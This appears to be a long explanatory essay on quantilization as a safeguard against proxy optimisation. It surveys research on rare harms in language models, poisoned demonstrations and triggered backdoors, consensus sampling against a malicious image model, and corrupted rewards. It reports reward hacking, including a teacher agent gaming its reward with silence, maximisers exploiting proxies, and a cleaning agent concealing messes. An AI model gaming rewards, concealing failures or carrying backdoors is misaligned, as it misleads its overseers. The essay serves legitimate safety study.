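All this assumes that the auditor recognises a bad action on seeing it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no harm to ask how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients took part and for how long. An auditor who catches only half of the bad actions needs twice as many samples, and more samples won't help with a kind of bad action that the auditor never notices. MIRI gives the example of a system meant to cure cancer that lowers cancer rates by raising the rate of another terminal illness. An auditor who looked only at the cancer figures would always approve that plan.

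### Estimating rare harms in language models

Sampling is much easier when γ is a language model, and a second model can judge the samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five models trained to refuse harmful requests on 313 such requests. Llama 3.1 8B's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests, so a test with one answer per request would have missed nearly all of these.

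Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples they need. They add a "steering" direction to the model's internal activations so that it misbehaves more often, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times likelier than the original to produce a particular harmful answer, they count each occurrence as one thousandth. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near one in 10,000.

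This would make a small q easier to justify, but unlike 3/n, an estimate of this kind isn't an upper limit. It will usually miss any kind of harm that the original model produces but the altered model seldom does. The estimate also depends on the judging model, just as the medical rule depends on the doctor. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a value of ε measured on one wording may be badly wrong for another.

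In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from measurements of how likely each query is to produce the unwanted behaviour. They find that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. For a quantilizer, such a forecast would be useful as a warning that q is too small, but it is a weaker reason to lower q because the trend may not continue.

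Plain sampling is no longer feasible for rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares methods for this range on small models, where the rare event is that a particular token is the model's top choice for the next token. The paper's own method splits the event into a series of more likely steps. For example, if a model passes each of six thresholds one time in ten, given that it has passed the one before, the event has a probability of one in a million.

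Some of the older methods search for inputs that trigger the event, often find none and return an estimate of exactly zero. With ε set to zero, the formula q ≥ ε/r would permit any q, including one so small that it amounts to maximisation. Another method tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu find that it can beat their own when the scoring penalises underestimates heavily, and they suggest that it may be preferable for cautious audits of catastrophic risks. That seems right for choosing q, since overestimating ε reduces usefulness somewhat, while underestimating it removes the protection.

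### When q is too large, too small or beyond repair

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has described how quantilization can fail even when the basic idea suits the problem. For example, q may be too large and let in too many mediocre actions. Suppose that, of 1,000 equally likely actions, two are bad and rank first, the next 20 are excellent and the rest are dull. With q = 0.5, the agent takes an excellent action only 4% of the time, compared with 2% under imitation. With q = 0.022, it takes one 91% of the time, but it takes a bad action the other 9%.

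If q is too small, every action kept is costly, as happens here at q = 0.002. Operators might not see this coming, because the proxy can rise while true utility falls. Suppose that, in the earlier table of guarantees, the hidden cost falls wholly on the top two actions in a thousand, at 2.5 each. True utility then equals the guaranteed figure in every row. As q goes from 0.1 to 0.01, the average proxy rises from 0.95 to 0.995, while true utility drops from 0.9 to 0.495. *Embedded Agency* describes the risk level as a knob that seems to improve performance as the designer turns it, until the system fails, which may happen suddenly.

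Armstrong objects that nobody knows at what q true utility drops. In one case he sketches, true utility is highest at a q of about 0.45 and collapses below 0.3. In another, the agent gains nothing from selection until q is below 0.2 and runs into trouble only below 0.05. No single q suits both cases, and the designer may not know which one applies, because plotting either curve requires knowing the true utility function. Carey found differences of this kind in practice. On a simulated hopping robot, q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation and larger values hardly helped, while on two other tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

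The ε/q rule is a partial answer because it requires only the share of bad actions, not the whole curve. A designer can use it to avoid the drop, but not to work out how much usefulness is lost by choosing a cautious q.

No q works in the last of Armstrong's cases, because the only way to get a high score is to do something harmful. In a sales office where nobody beats the average without misleading customers, for example, every step from imitation towards maximisation makes things worse. Armstrong concludes that the designer has chosen a terrible proxy. An audit of ordinary sales ought to reveal this. If half of them involve deception, ε is 0.5 and no q can bring the guaranteed risk below 50%.

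Armstrong also considered keeping every action whose score is within some percentage of the maximum, however rare those actions are. This is less likely to let in mediocre actions and more likely to keep only harmful ones. He thought it would work best if the designer first made sure a safe way to score well existed. For an agent that has to make one paperclip, with its utility capped at one, the designer could leave steel, a small furnace and some manipulator arms within reach. Many slightly different safe plans would then score close to the maximum, and the agent would probably pick one of them. The designer still has to predict correctly that such plans exist, which is easy for a paperclip and much harder for a task no one has done before.

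## What the base distribution must contain

Every limit on a quantilizer's risk or cost is a multiple of the risk or cost of the base distribution γ, so a bad γ gives a bad guarantee at any value of q. MIRI warns that the results depend strongly on how the designer specifies γ. Harmful actions must be very rare in γ, and good actions must be common enough for the agent to find them.

### Actions that people never take

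An action outside the support has a base probability of zero, so its hidden cost, however large, adds nothing to k, the average hidden cost under γ. Carey proves that an agent with any chance of taking such an action has no lower limit on its true utility. Suppose a trading agent has a one-in-a-million chance of signing a kind of contract that no human trader has signed. If the contract does a trillion dollars of hidden harm, the agent's expected loss from it is a million dollars, and an audit of human trading could not have revealed the danger.

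A quantilizer that samples from γ itself never takes such an action, but an agent trained on demonstrations only approximates γ. In Carey's experiment with a simulated hopping robot, networks predicted how likely a human player was to push each joint one way (−1), the other way (1) or not at all (0). The robot then made the average predicted movement. If the players pushed a joint each way half the time, the robot would hold it still, which none of the players did.

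Small samples make the approximation worse. Carey's quantilizers imitated the best-scoring fraction q of recorded games. There were 3,835 recordings for the hopping robot and 380 for a pinball game, so q = 0.01 leaves about 38 games for the robot and four for pinball.

### Good actions must be common enough

If the good actions have total probability g under γ, the ratio limit means a quantilizer takes one of them with probability at most g/q. For it to take one at least half the time, g must be at least q/2, which is once in 200 draws when q = 0.01. Researchers who study language models call this kind of requirement coverage.

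A base distribution γ made of random actions will rarely produce useful behaviour. A humanoid robot that sends random signals to its motors will twitch on the floor and almost never make a cup of coffee. People steering the robot with a joystick might make coffee half the time. If γ consists of their attempts and the score ranks the successes above the failures, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 will make coffee every time.

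A model of human behaviour can also be too accurate to serve as γ. If it predicts one action with near certainty, the agent has almost nothing else to choose from. One suggestion is to predict what the person would do if the options came in a different order, the room were a little warmer or a random word had just come to mind. People often fail to choose a plan simply because they didn't think of it, and small changes like these might bring it to mind. The method fails when the changed detail is relevant to the decision, as temperature is to whether to wear a jacket.

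The designer can make good actions more common by drawing on a wider range of behaviour, but this usually lets in more bad actions too. If the designer accepts a risk of r, the smallest permitted q is ε/r, and the chance of a good action is then at most

g/q = r × g/ε.

A wider γ therefore helps only if it increases the share of good actions by a larger factor than the share of bad ones. The illustrative figures below use r = 5% and assume that good plans always score well enough to be kept.

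| Source of plans | Good plans (g) | Bad plans (ε) | Smallest q | Chance of a good plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary engineers | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.02 | 5% |
| Leading engineers | 4% | 0.5% | 0.1 | 40% |
| Automated search | 4% | 4% | 0.8 | 5% |

Automated search produces both good and bad plans 40 times as often as ordinary engineers do, so the designer gains nothing by switching to it.

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn considers taking γ from a language model trained on human writing, with a prompt that asks how a good person would carry out the task. Asking for an extremely capable person improves the plans, but also makes the model more likely to imitate, say, a biologist whose well-meant invention makes engineered pandemics easier. Lowering q strengthens both effects. The agent may then pick the plans of biologists more brilliant than any now alive, or of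 a deceptive AI pretending to be such a biologist.

Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful. A reply to the post accepts this but says that the quantilizer should be compared with a system that has no human-like γ, and that an unsafe training distribution is a bigger problem than the quantilizer's selection from it. That fits the table, where the choice of source matters far more than fine adjustments of q.

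Another reply is to retrain the model on its own outputs, so that its standard of good work slowly rises. This changes γ a little at a time, and the changes multiply. If each round copied the top half of the previous round's outputs (q = 0.5), the probability of some actions could double every round, making them 1,024 times likelier after ten rounds than at the start.

### Is a quantilizer just an optimiser with a short output?

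A quantilizer applies at most log2(1/q) bits of selection, measured in the same bits Taylor used for unnaturalness. Each extra bit doubles the number of draws an agent has to score, which is one reason Jermyn doubts that quantilizers can compete with training a larger model.

A November 2021 forum post listed on LessWrong's quantilization page uses this measure to argue that quantilizers fail. It compares a quantilizer that has q = 2⁻ⁿ with a perfect optimiser that can output only n bits. According to the post, the two do equally well at any goal, to within a fixed number of bits.

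To show that the quantilizer does at least as well, the post assumes that γ gives strategies about the same probabilities as typing computer programs at random would. A strategy that takes n bits to write down then has a base probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. If q equals the base probability of the best such strategy, everything in the kept part scores at least as well as that strategy.

The argument that the optimiser does at least as well uses a long numbered list of strategies that a pseudo-random number generator has drawn from γ. If the list has a few times 2ⁿ entries, it will almost certainly include a strategy from the top 2⁻ⁿ fraction of γ. The optimiser can specify that strategy's position in about n bits, with an instruction such as "carry out number 517", and so match the quantilizer. The post adds that people at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs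 and outputs, and generally found the idea unsatisfactory. It therefore concludes that quantilizers are a failure as well.

According to the replies, the result depends entirely on γ. With a human-like γ, the assumption about short programs fails, because a harmful plan can be easy to write down and still be something people almost never do. Hardly any trader would carry out the plan "Empty every account you can reach", for example, though it is very short. The numbered list still works, but the result is less alarming. At q = 0.25, the equivalent optimiser has two bits of output, which only let it choose among about four things that a person might have done.

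According to one reply, agents with equivalent outputs may still work differently inside. For example, a system might use rowhammer, an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. A limit on the actions the system officially chooses would not cover such an attack.

The objection seems right when the base distribution γ covers all programs or all random strategies, since nobody has checked that harmful ones are rare among them. It may also apply to a human-like γ, depending on how closely a designer can approximate one.

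### Learning the base distribution from people

An ideal learner brings back some of the probability on short programs. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a reinforcement-learning agent that must stay close to an imitation of trusted people. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the probability ratio.

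Training penalises an imitator heavily for giving a low probability to something people do, but only slightly for giving a small probability to something they never do. Suppose people never take a certain action and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1%. The imitation is nearly perfect by the usual measure, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could take that action 10% of the time.

A careful learner can't avoid such errors in an unfamiliar situation. Cohen and colleagues consider a Bayesian imitator that weighs every program that might describe the people it observes and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. For any program that has predicted the people well so far, a second program makes the same predictions until some new kind of event happens, then switches to pursuing maximum reward. If the switch takes Δ extra bits to write, the second program starts with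 2^(−Δ) times the first one's weight. No amount of data from before the event can reduce that share, because the two programs' predictions are identical until then.

When the event comes, the imitator must therefore assign the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least roughly 2^(−Δ), however cautious the people were. An agent that may diverge by about Δ bits can wait for the event and then pursue reward without restraint. The switch is short if the event is easy to describe, and a rule such as "add up the rewards" is also short.

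More data helps very little. As data accumulates, some simple events happen for the first time, but others still haven't happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen increases extremely slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering new road conditions despite having enormous datasets.

The theorem is more worrying for an agent with a large allowance than for a quantilizer with a moderate q. If the switch takes 50 bits, q = 0.01 raises its probability to only about one in ten trillion. But there are many possible switches, and the designer needs to know their combined probability, for which the theorem gives no upper bound.

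### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this reasoning with Mixtral 8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A separate model rated how positive each student reply was, and that rating was the agent's reward. Over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), the agent could diverge from Mixtral by a total of 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits).

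When allowed 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half of the maximum reward. Mixtral readily continues a pattern of mutual silence, so the first few silences used much of the allowed divergence and later ones added almost none. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more rewards into the conversation. With 10 nats, it learned to stay silent too, but did so less reliably.

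GPT-3.5 Turbo, used as a judge, rated plain Mixtral's teaching above the agent's in 88.7% of comparisons when the agent's divergence from Mixtral was 20 nats, and in 84.7% when it was 10. Ten nats is a probability ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so the agent had probably moved much further from real people than from Mixtral.

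The experiment shows an agent exploiting a simple behaviour that the imitator had failed to rule out. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that reward-seeking plans are simple in general. The selection was also much stronger than in most of the examples above, where q = 0.01, for instance, allows fewer than seven bits.

### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy uses an imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It keeps every model of the demonstrator that is still reasonably plausible and assigns each action the lowest probability any of them assigns it. If three models assign an action probabilities of 2%, 1% and zero, the imitator assigns it zero. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

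If the correct model is among those kept, no action is more likely under the imitator than under the real demonstrator. A quantilizer that took each action with at most 1/q times the imitator's probability would therefore also take it with at most 1/q times the demonstrator's probability. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as going from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

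The imitator asks for help less often over time, since the cubes of its request probabilities have a finite sum. It also comes to resemble the demonstrator, but slowly. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* proves that the total divergence between the two after t steps grows no faster than t^(2/3), so halving the upper bound on the average divergence per step takes eight times as many steps.

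Cohen and colleagues could not test the remedy because nobody knew how to compute this imitator efficiently. They suggest that several trained models might stand in for the full set of plausible models. They hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the collection might leave out the one model that would have ruled out the harmful action. They also accept that keeping an agent's behaviour close to that of people may stop it from doing much better than they do.

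### Poisoned demonstrations

Even a perfect imitator will copy whatever an attacker adds to its data. If an attacker supplies a fraction p of the demonstrations and all of them show the same harmful action, the imitator gives that action a probability of at least p. If the action also has the highest score, a quantilizer takes it with a probability of at least p/q. Poisoning 1% of the data then gives the attacker at least a 10% chance of success at q = 0.1 and certain success at q = 0.01.

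Forged scores can't push the risk above ε/q, but poisoned demonstrations increase ε itself. The Countdown-Code experiments showed that very few bad examples can be enough to do this.

An attacker can make the harmful behaviour appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Security researchers call this a backdoor. An auditor who never used the phrase could draw 30,000 harmless samples even if ε were 100% on inputs that contained it.

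### Sampling from several models

One defence is to rely on several models instead of one. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) assumes that a designer has k models, at least s of which are safe, but doesn't know which ones.

1. Pick a model at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Look up the probability that each of the k models gives to this answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these figures divided by the average of all k.
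4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

Suppose two of three models are safe. The safe models give an ordinary answer probabilities of 2% and 3%, and the malicious one gives it zero. The two lowest probabilities average 1% and all three average 1.67%, so the method accepts the answer 60% of the time, which is the ratio of the two averages. If the malicious model instead proposes a harmful answer to which it gives a probability of 50% and each safe model gives 0.001%, the method accepts it about six times in 100,000.

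In the proof, each round draws a given answer with a probability equal to the average of the probabilities that the k models assign to it. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability gives the average of the s smallest of those probabilities, which can't be larger than the average over the s safe models. With at most R rounds, the probability of any kind of harmful answer is therefore at most R times the safe models' average probability of giving it. This bound has the same form as the quantilizer's, with R in place of 1/q, and it holds even if the remaining models collude.

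An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor must therefore plant the same one in more than k − s models. This is hard if different organisations trained the models on different data, but much easier if they all collected the same poisoned web pages. Kalai and colleagues expect less protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that circumvent a model's safety training, because some jailbreaks work on many models.

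### How much the models must overlap

The method gives answers only where the safe models agree to some extent. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities. If one model answers yes 60% of the time and the other 50%, and both otherwise answer no, the overlap is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Two models that never give the same answer have an overlap of zero.

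If each round ends in acceptance with probability Z, the method abstains after R rounds with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, Z is at least 0.1. The method then abstains at most 35% of the time after 10 rounds and at most about 1% after 44, but the extra rounds make the limit on risk 4.4 times as high. Of the two limits, only the one on abstention requires a majority of safe models.

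An accepted answer is at most 1/Z times as likely as it is under the average of the safe models, and Kalai and colleagues prove that no method that always answers can guarantee a smaller ratio. If a designer used the distribution of accepted answers as γ for a quantilizer, each of the quantilizer's answers would be at most 1/(qZ) times as likely as under that average, which is 100 times when q and Z are both 0.1.

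Overlap is hard to achieve for long texts, because small differences in wording or punctuation can accumulate until two harmless models hardly ever give the same page a similar probability. It is easier to achieve for short answers, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas. Kalai and colleagues suggest having large models give hints to a small model that is unlikely to hide anything harmful, and letting the small model write the answer. The large models could also check the result.

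The image experiment avoided the problem by using the same image generator, Janus-Pro-7B, for both safe sources. A third source produced ordinary-looking pictures that hid a 20-digit card number. Choosing a source at random would have returned such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one in 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round and on none with four. With so few prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could still be as high as 12%. The third source was also easy to catch, because it gave its own picture a probability of 1.

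Requiring the models to agree rules out any brilliant answer that only one of them would have found. Kalai and colleagues accept this because the one outstanding model might also be the malicious one. They cite Dual_EC_DRBG, a NIST-standard random-number generator that turned out to contain a backdoor planted by the US National Security Agency.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that consensus sampling abstains too often and that colluding models can weaken it. The paper's alternative never abstains. After R rejections, it returns one of the rejected answers that had the best chance of acceptance. The paper reports safer and more useful results than consensus sampling at a similar speed.

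However, its guarantee assumes that the chance of reaching this last stage is negligible, which is true only when the models overlap well or the number of rounds is very large. If Z is 0.001 and there are 10 rounds, the method reaches the last stage 99% of the time, and consensus sampling would abstain in all of those cases.

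## When the score can be wrong in both directions

The lower bound on a quantilizer's true utility, expected proxy minus k/q, assumes that the proxy never understates an action's value. Profit can easily violate this assumption. It doesn't count the pensions that a crash would destroy, but it also doesn't count any good that a trade does, such as keeping a sound company in business. An agent that ranks trades by profit may drop the trades with the largest uncounted benefits.

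### The robust reward problem

Carey puts the question in a general form called a robust reward problem. It consists of a set of actions, an explicit reward that the agent can see, a set of possible implicit rewards that it can't see, and a distribution of human demonstrations. The explicit reward is the proxy, the demonstrations supply γ, and

true utility = explicit reward + implicit reward.

The implicit reward is the hidden cost with its sign reversed. It is negative where the designers forgot a harm and positive where they forgot a benefit. The demonstrations are k-adequate if the implicit reward averages at least −k under γ. The agent aims to maximise the true utility it can guarantee for every implicit reward in the set that meets this condition.

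This is Taylor's game against an adversary, except that the adversary can now assign benefits as well as harms. This matters because k is a net figure. Traders whose conduct has an average implicit reward of zero may still do a great deal of hidden harm if they do an equal amount of hidden good. If the adversary assigns benefits to actions the agent avoids, it can assign more harm to the ones the agent takes.

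### If hidden benefits have a ceiling

Suppose the implicit reward of an action is never more than c. Carey's guarantee for a quantilizer is then

expected true utility ≥ expected proxy − k/q − (1 − q)c/q.

To see why, we can define each action's cost as c minus its implicit reward. This cost is never negative, so the ordinary cost limit applies. Its average is at most c + k under γ, and therefore at most (c + k)/q under the quantilizer. The average implicit reward is then at least c − (c + k)/q, which gives the last two terms above. When c = 0, this reduces to the earlier floor.

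No rule has a better guarantee than quantilizing with a suitable q. The adversary can respond to any rule by putting all the harm on the action with the largest probability ratio and giving every other action the full benefit c. The largest ratio therefore determines the loss, and quantilizing achieves the highest proxy score for a given largest ratio.

Allowing for even small hidden benefits can greatly reduce a quantilizer's guarantee. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and k = 0.005, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 guarantees 0.9 if there are no hidden benefits. If hidden benefits can reach 0.1, the guarantee falls to 0, and the best q is then about 0.46, which guarantees 0.64. If hidden benefits can reach 0.495 or more, the best choice is imitation.

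### If hidden losses have a floor

Now suppose the implicit reward can't fall below −c but has no upper limit. A fund that makes small research grants is in roughly this position, since it can lose only the grant but might pay for a discovery worth far more than expected. A maximiser is guaranteed the highest proxy minus c, because no action can lose more than c. Imitation still guarantees the average proxy minus k.

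A quantilizer does worse than the better of these two. If it gives some action zero probability, the adversary can give that action a benefit large enough to offset a loss of c on every other action, keeping the average under γ at −k. The quantilizer then loses c whichever action it draws. The maximiser also loses c, but it starts from a higher proxy score.

According to Carey's theorem for this case, no rule can guarantee more than maximisation or more than imitation. This can't be right as worded, because whenever the guarantees of those two rules differ, one guarantees more than the other. The proof does show that no rule, including quantilization, can guarantee more than the better of the two.

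### If there is no limit either way

Suppose people choose actions A and B equally often. A has a proxy score of 1 and B a score of 0, so a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always takes A. If A also has a hidden harm of 1,000 and B a hidden benefit of 1,000, the demonstrations are perfectly adequate, with k = 0, and people get an average true utility of 0.5, but the quantilizer gets −999.

A more timid rule has no guarantee either. An agent that takes A 51% of the time gains 0.01 in proxy and loses 2% of the hidden amount, which the adversary can make as large as it likes. If the hidden amount is a million, the agent loses 20,000. Carey proves that no rule other than imitation has a guarantee. An imitator takes each action exactly as often as people do, so its average implicit reward equals theirs, which the demonstrations already show to be at least −k.

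The table gives the guarantees for evenly spread scores with k = 0.005.

| Implicit reward | Imitation | q = 0.1 | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never positive | 0.495 | 0.9 | None |
| At most 0.1 | 0.495 | 0 | None |
| At least −0.2 | 0.495 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| At least −0.6 | 0.495 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| No limits | 0.495 | None | None |

### A limit on the typical error

An adversary with unlimited harms and benefits is a severe test, and most designers know something about how large the errors usually are. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this kind of knowledge, requiring only that the proxy correlate with the true reward under a base policy, which takes the role of γ. The proxy can err in either direction, and its errors can be arbitrarily large where the base policy rarely or never goes. In the paper's traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable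 proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward for an agent that pays a penalty for departing from the base policy. The stronger the correlation, the smaller the penalty can be. They measure departure by the chi-squared divergence, which for a single decision is the average squared probability ratio under γ, minus 1. A quantilizer's divergence is at most 1/q − 1, because none of its ratios exceeds 1/q. If σ is the standard deviation of the implicit reward under γ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

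expected true utility ≥ expected proxy − k − σ√(1/q − 1).

So a quantilizer has a guarantee even when errors go both ways, provided the designer can quantify σ. The loss from selection is at most 3σ at q = 0.1 and about 10σ at q = 0.01. In the two-action example, σ is 1,000 and the formula gives −999, which is exactly what the agent gets.

σ is the weak point, because rare, huge errors of the kind El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied can dominate it without ever turning up in an audit.

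### Distant effects of ordinary actions

Taylor worries that selection may keep bad butterfly effects and lose the good ones that offset them, which is an example of error in both directions. Where the good and bad effects nearly cancel under γ, k measures only the small difference between them.

*Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, by the economist Tyler Cowen, discusses people's ignorance of such effects as a problem for moral theory. Many decisions set off long chain reactions, and Cowen considers the possibility that people can't know 90%, or even 99.9%, of what counts towards a good outcome. If that is roughly right, an auditor who approves an ordinary action has checked very little of its value.

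Whether this hurts a quantilizer depends on whether its ranking is related to the actions' distant effects. Suppose a fair coin decides whether each action's distant effect is worth 1,000 or −1,000, regardless of its score. A quantilizer that picks at random from 10,000 equally likely actions will then usually have an average distant effect within about 20 of zero, because the actions it dropped had bad distant effects as well as good ones.

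But a very capable agent might predict the remote effects. An agent scored on a company's profit over fifty years, for example, might foresee which routine purchases will eventually ruin a competitor and the town around it. People make purchases like these every day, so none is rare under γ. If half of all purchases do serious harm in the end, ε is 0.5 and no q is safe, as in the sales office where half the sales involved deception. The auditor, who can't see fifty years ahead, would have estimated ε to be near zero.

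One reply is that operators could notice the missing benefits, switch the agent off and add those benefits to the score. The reply treats losing benefits that nobody knew about as acceptable. Correcting the score this way works for effects that show up quickly, such as customers who stop getting refunds, but is much less convincing for effects that take decades. Accepting the loss of unknown benefits also overlooks the unknown harms that those benefits used to balance.

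Carey thinks that a fully general, autonomous task is best modelled with no limit on the score's error in either direction, which leaves imitation as the only option. Quantilization might still suit a narrower task, but the designers would have to put everything important into either the score or the demonstrations, and the agent would have to leave huge unseen benefits roughly as frequent as they were. A score that ignores the distant future would probably help with this last condition, since the agent would have less reason to sort actions by their remote effects.

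### Carey's experiments

In 2019, Carey tested quantilization on modified versions of three standard game environments, treating a policy for a whole game as an "action". The imitator copied all the recorded human games instead of only the best-scoring fraction q, and the maximiser was a reinforcement-learning agent trained on the proxy.

| | Mountain Car | Hopper | Video Pinball |
|---|---|---|---|
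| Demonstrations | 901 | 3,835 | 380 |
| Proxy | Rightward displacement at each step | Average forward lean | In-game score |
| True reward | −1 per step | Duration plus distance travelled | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball |
| Maximiser's behaviour | Stays on the right-hand hill and doesn't finish | Leans forward and falls over | Traps the ball between two bumpers |
| Quantilizers compared with imitation | Somewhat worse | Clearly better at q = 0.01 only | Somewhat worse |

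In Mountain Car, a car must leave a valley and reach a finish line on the right. The true reward favours speed, but the proxy rewards every step the car spends on the right, so an agent gains by stopping short of the line. In Hopper, a one-legged robot must travel as far as it can without falling. Leaning forward correlated with good performance in the human games, so it is a sensible proxy until an agent maximises it. The pinball penalty is a weight λ times the proportion of time the ball spends between the upper-right bumpers, where an agent can keep it bouncing indefinitely by nudging the table.

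Carey recorded the Mountain Car games by hand, played Hopper with a student volunteer for about four hours, and took the pinball games from an existing collection of human play. The maximisers used SARSA for Mountain Car, PPO for Hopper and Rainbow for pinball. Carey chose SARSA because it could learn Mountain Car well when given the true reward. A deep Q-learner got stuck even with the true reward, so its failure on the proxy would not have been evidence that the proxy was at fault.

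All three maximisers earned a high proxy reward and a low true reward, and the quantilizers beat them on true reward every time. But in Mountain Car and pinball, imitation did better still, which weakens the case for quantilization. There, copying people was enough to avoid the maximiser's mistake, and selecting among their games lowered the true reward.

The only clear gain over imitation came in Hopper at q = 0.01, where the selected games were also better by the true reward. The paper is inconsistent about which values of q it tested. Its methods section gives a range from 0.125 to 0.5, which excludes this best result, while its results chart shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five random seeds.

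According to the theory, pinball should have suited quantilization best. Trapping the ball can only lower the true reward below the score, so the implicit reward is never positive. In the other two games the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, and a quantilizer has no guarantee. But as q fell, the proxy rose in those two games and showed no clear trend in pinball. The networks apparently failed to turn better-scoring demonstrations into better-scoring play. If so, the pinball result is stronger evidence about the training than about the theorem. The pinball comparison also depends on λ, whose value Carey doesn't report.

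Carey names two sources of error that the theorems leave out: the limited sample of games and the networks' imperfect imitation. Both probably mattered most in pinball, which had the fewest demonstrations and the most complicated input, screen images.

The paper's abstract nevertheless says that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, also says it beat both imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning in all the environments. The paper's results section supports only the claim that it beat reinforcement learning.

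### Later tests

Carey's code is public, but no title on LessWrong's list of quantilization posts, which runs to June 2025, mentions a replication. An earlier gridworld experiment by Everitt and colleagues favoured quantilization, but its score never understated the true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues confirmed the failure of the maximisers by training agents on proxies for traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and the quality of a language model's answers. In each setting, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but the agent that maximised the proxy earned a lower true reward than the base policy did. They addressed this by penalising departures from the base policy, so their results don't show how a quantilizer would have performed.

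*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) also tests a different remedy, but one of its results is relevant to ranking by proxy. An agent trained on the proxy alone earned a proxy reward of 23 and a true reward of 0. It made no deliveries and took two "cover" actions, which conceal a mess. A second agent, trained with an added constraint, also earned a proxy reward of 23, but it covered nothing and earned a true reward of 2. A quantilizer would rank the two policies equally and choose between them in the same proportion as people do.

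## Corrupted rewards in reinforcement learning

The agents discussed so far choose from a scored list of actions and draw on a record of human behaviour. A reinforcement-learning agent often has neither. It moves from one situation to the next, learns the reward for each by visiting it, and may never see a person do the task. Everitt and colleagues asked how well quantilization works in this setting when some situations give a false reward.

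### A decision process with two rewards

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. Everitt and colleagues split the reward in two:

- The true reward R(s), between 0 and 1, is how good it really is to be in state s.
- The corruption function C_s turns the true reward of state s into a reading.
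- The observed reward, C_s(R(s)), is that reading, and it is all the agent sees.

The observed reward is the proxy. It equals the true reward in sound states but not in corrupt ones. For the robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower, C_s maps every true reward to 1. C_s doesn't change over time.

Regret is how much less true reward an agent gets than an ideal agent that knew the whole process from the start. Since the designers don't know which process the agent will face, Everitt and colleagues look at the largest regret over all possible processes.

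### No free lunch

If any true reward and any corruption function are possible, no agent can be guaranteed to do well. Every process has a mirror image in which each state's true reward is 1 − R(s) instead of R(s), and a different corruption function produces the same observed rewards. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If its true rewards over t steps add up to G in the original, they add up to t − G in the mirror image.

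Let M be the most that any policy could collect in the original, and L the least. The agent's regret there is M − G. In the mirror image, the best policy collects t − L and the agent collects t − G, so the agent's regret is G − L. The two regrets add up to M − L, the regret of the worst possible policy in the original, so at least one of them is half of that or more. Since this holds for the process where M − L is largest, no agent's worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst agent.

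A robot that avoids the shower and bakes cakes instead is no safer, because its observations don't rule out that the reward readings for baking are the false ones and that its designers want it to shower.

Errors that occur at random times are much easier to handle. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, study Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. In their model, each reward reading has a small probability p of being exposed to an adversary, who can replace it with any number. The learner collects readings in batches, limits extreme values to a cut-off, and updates its estimates once per batch. When only rewards are corrupt, the error that remains with enough data is proportional to √p.

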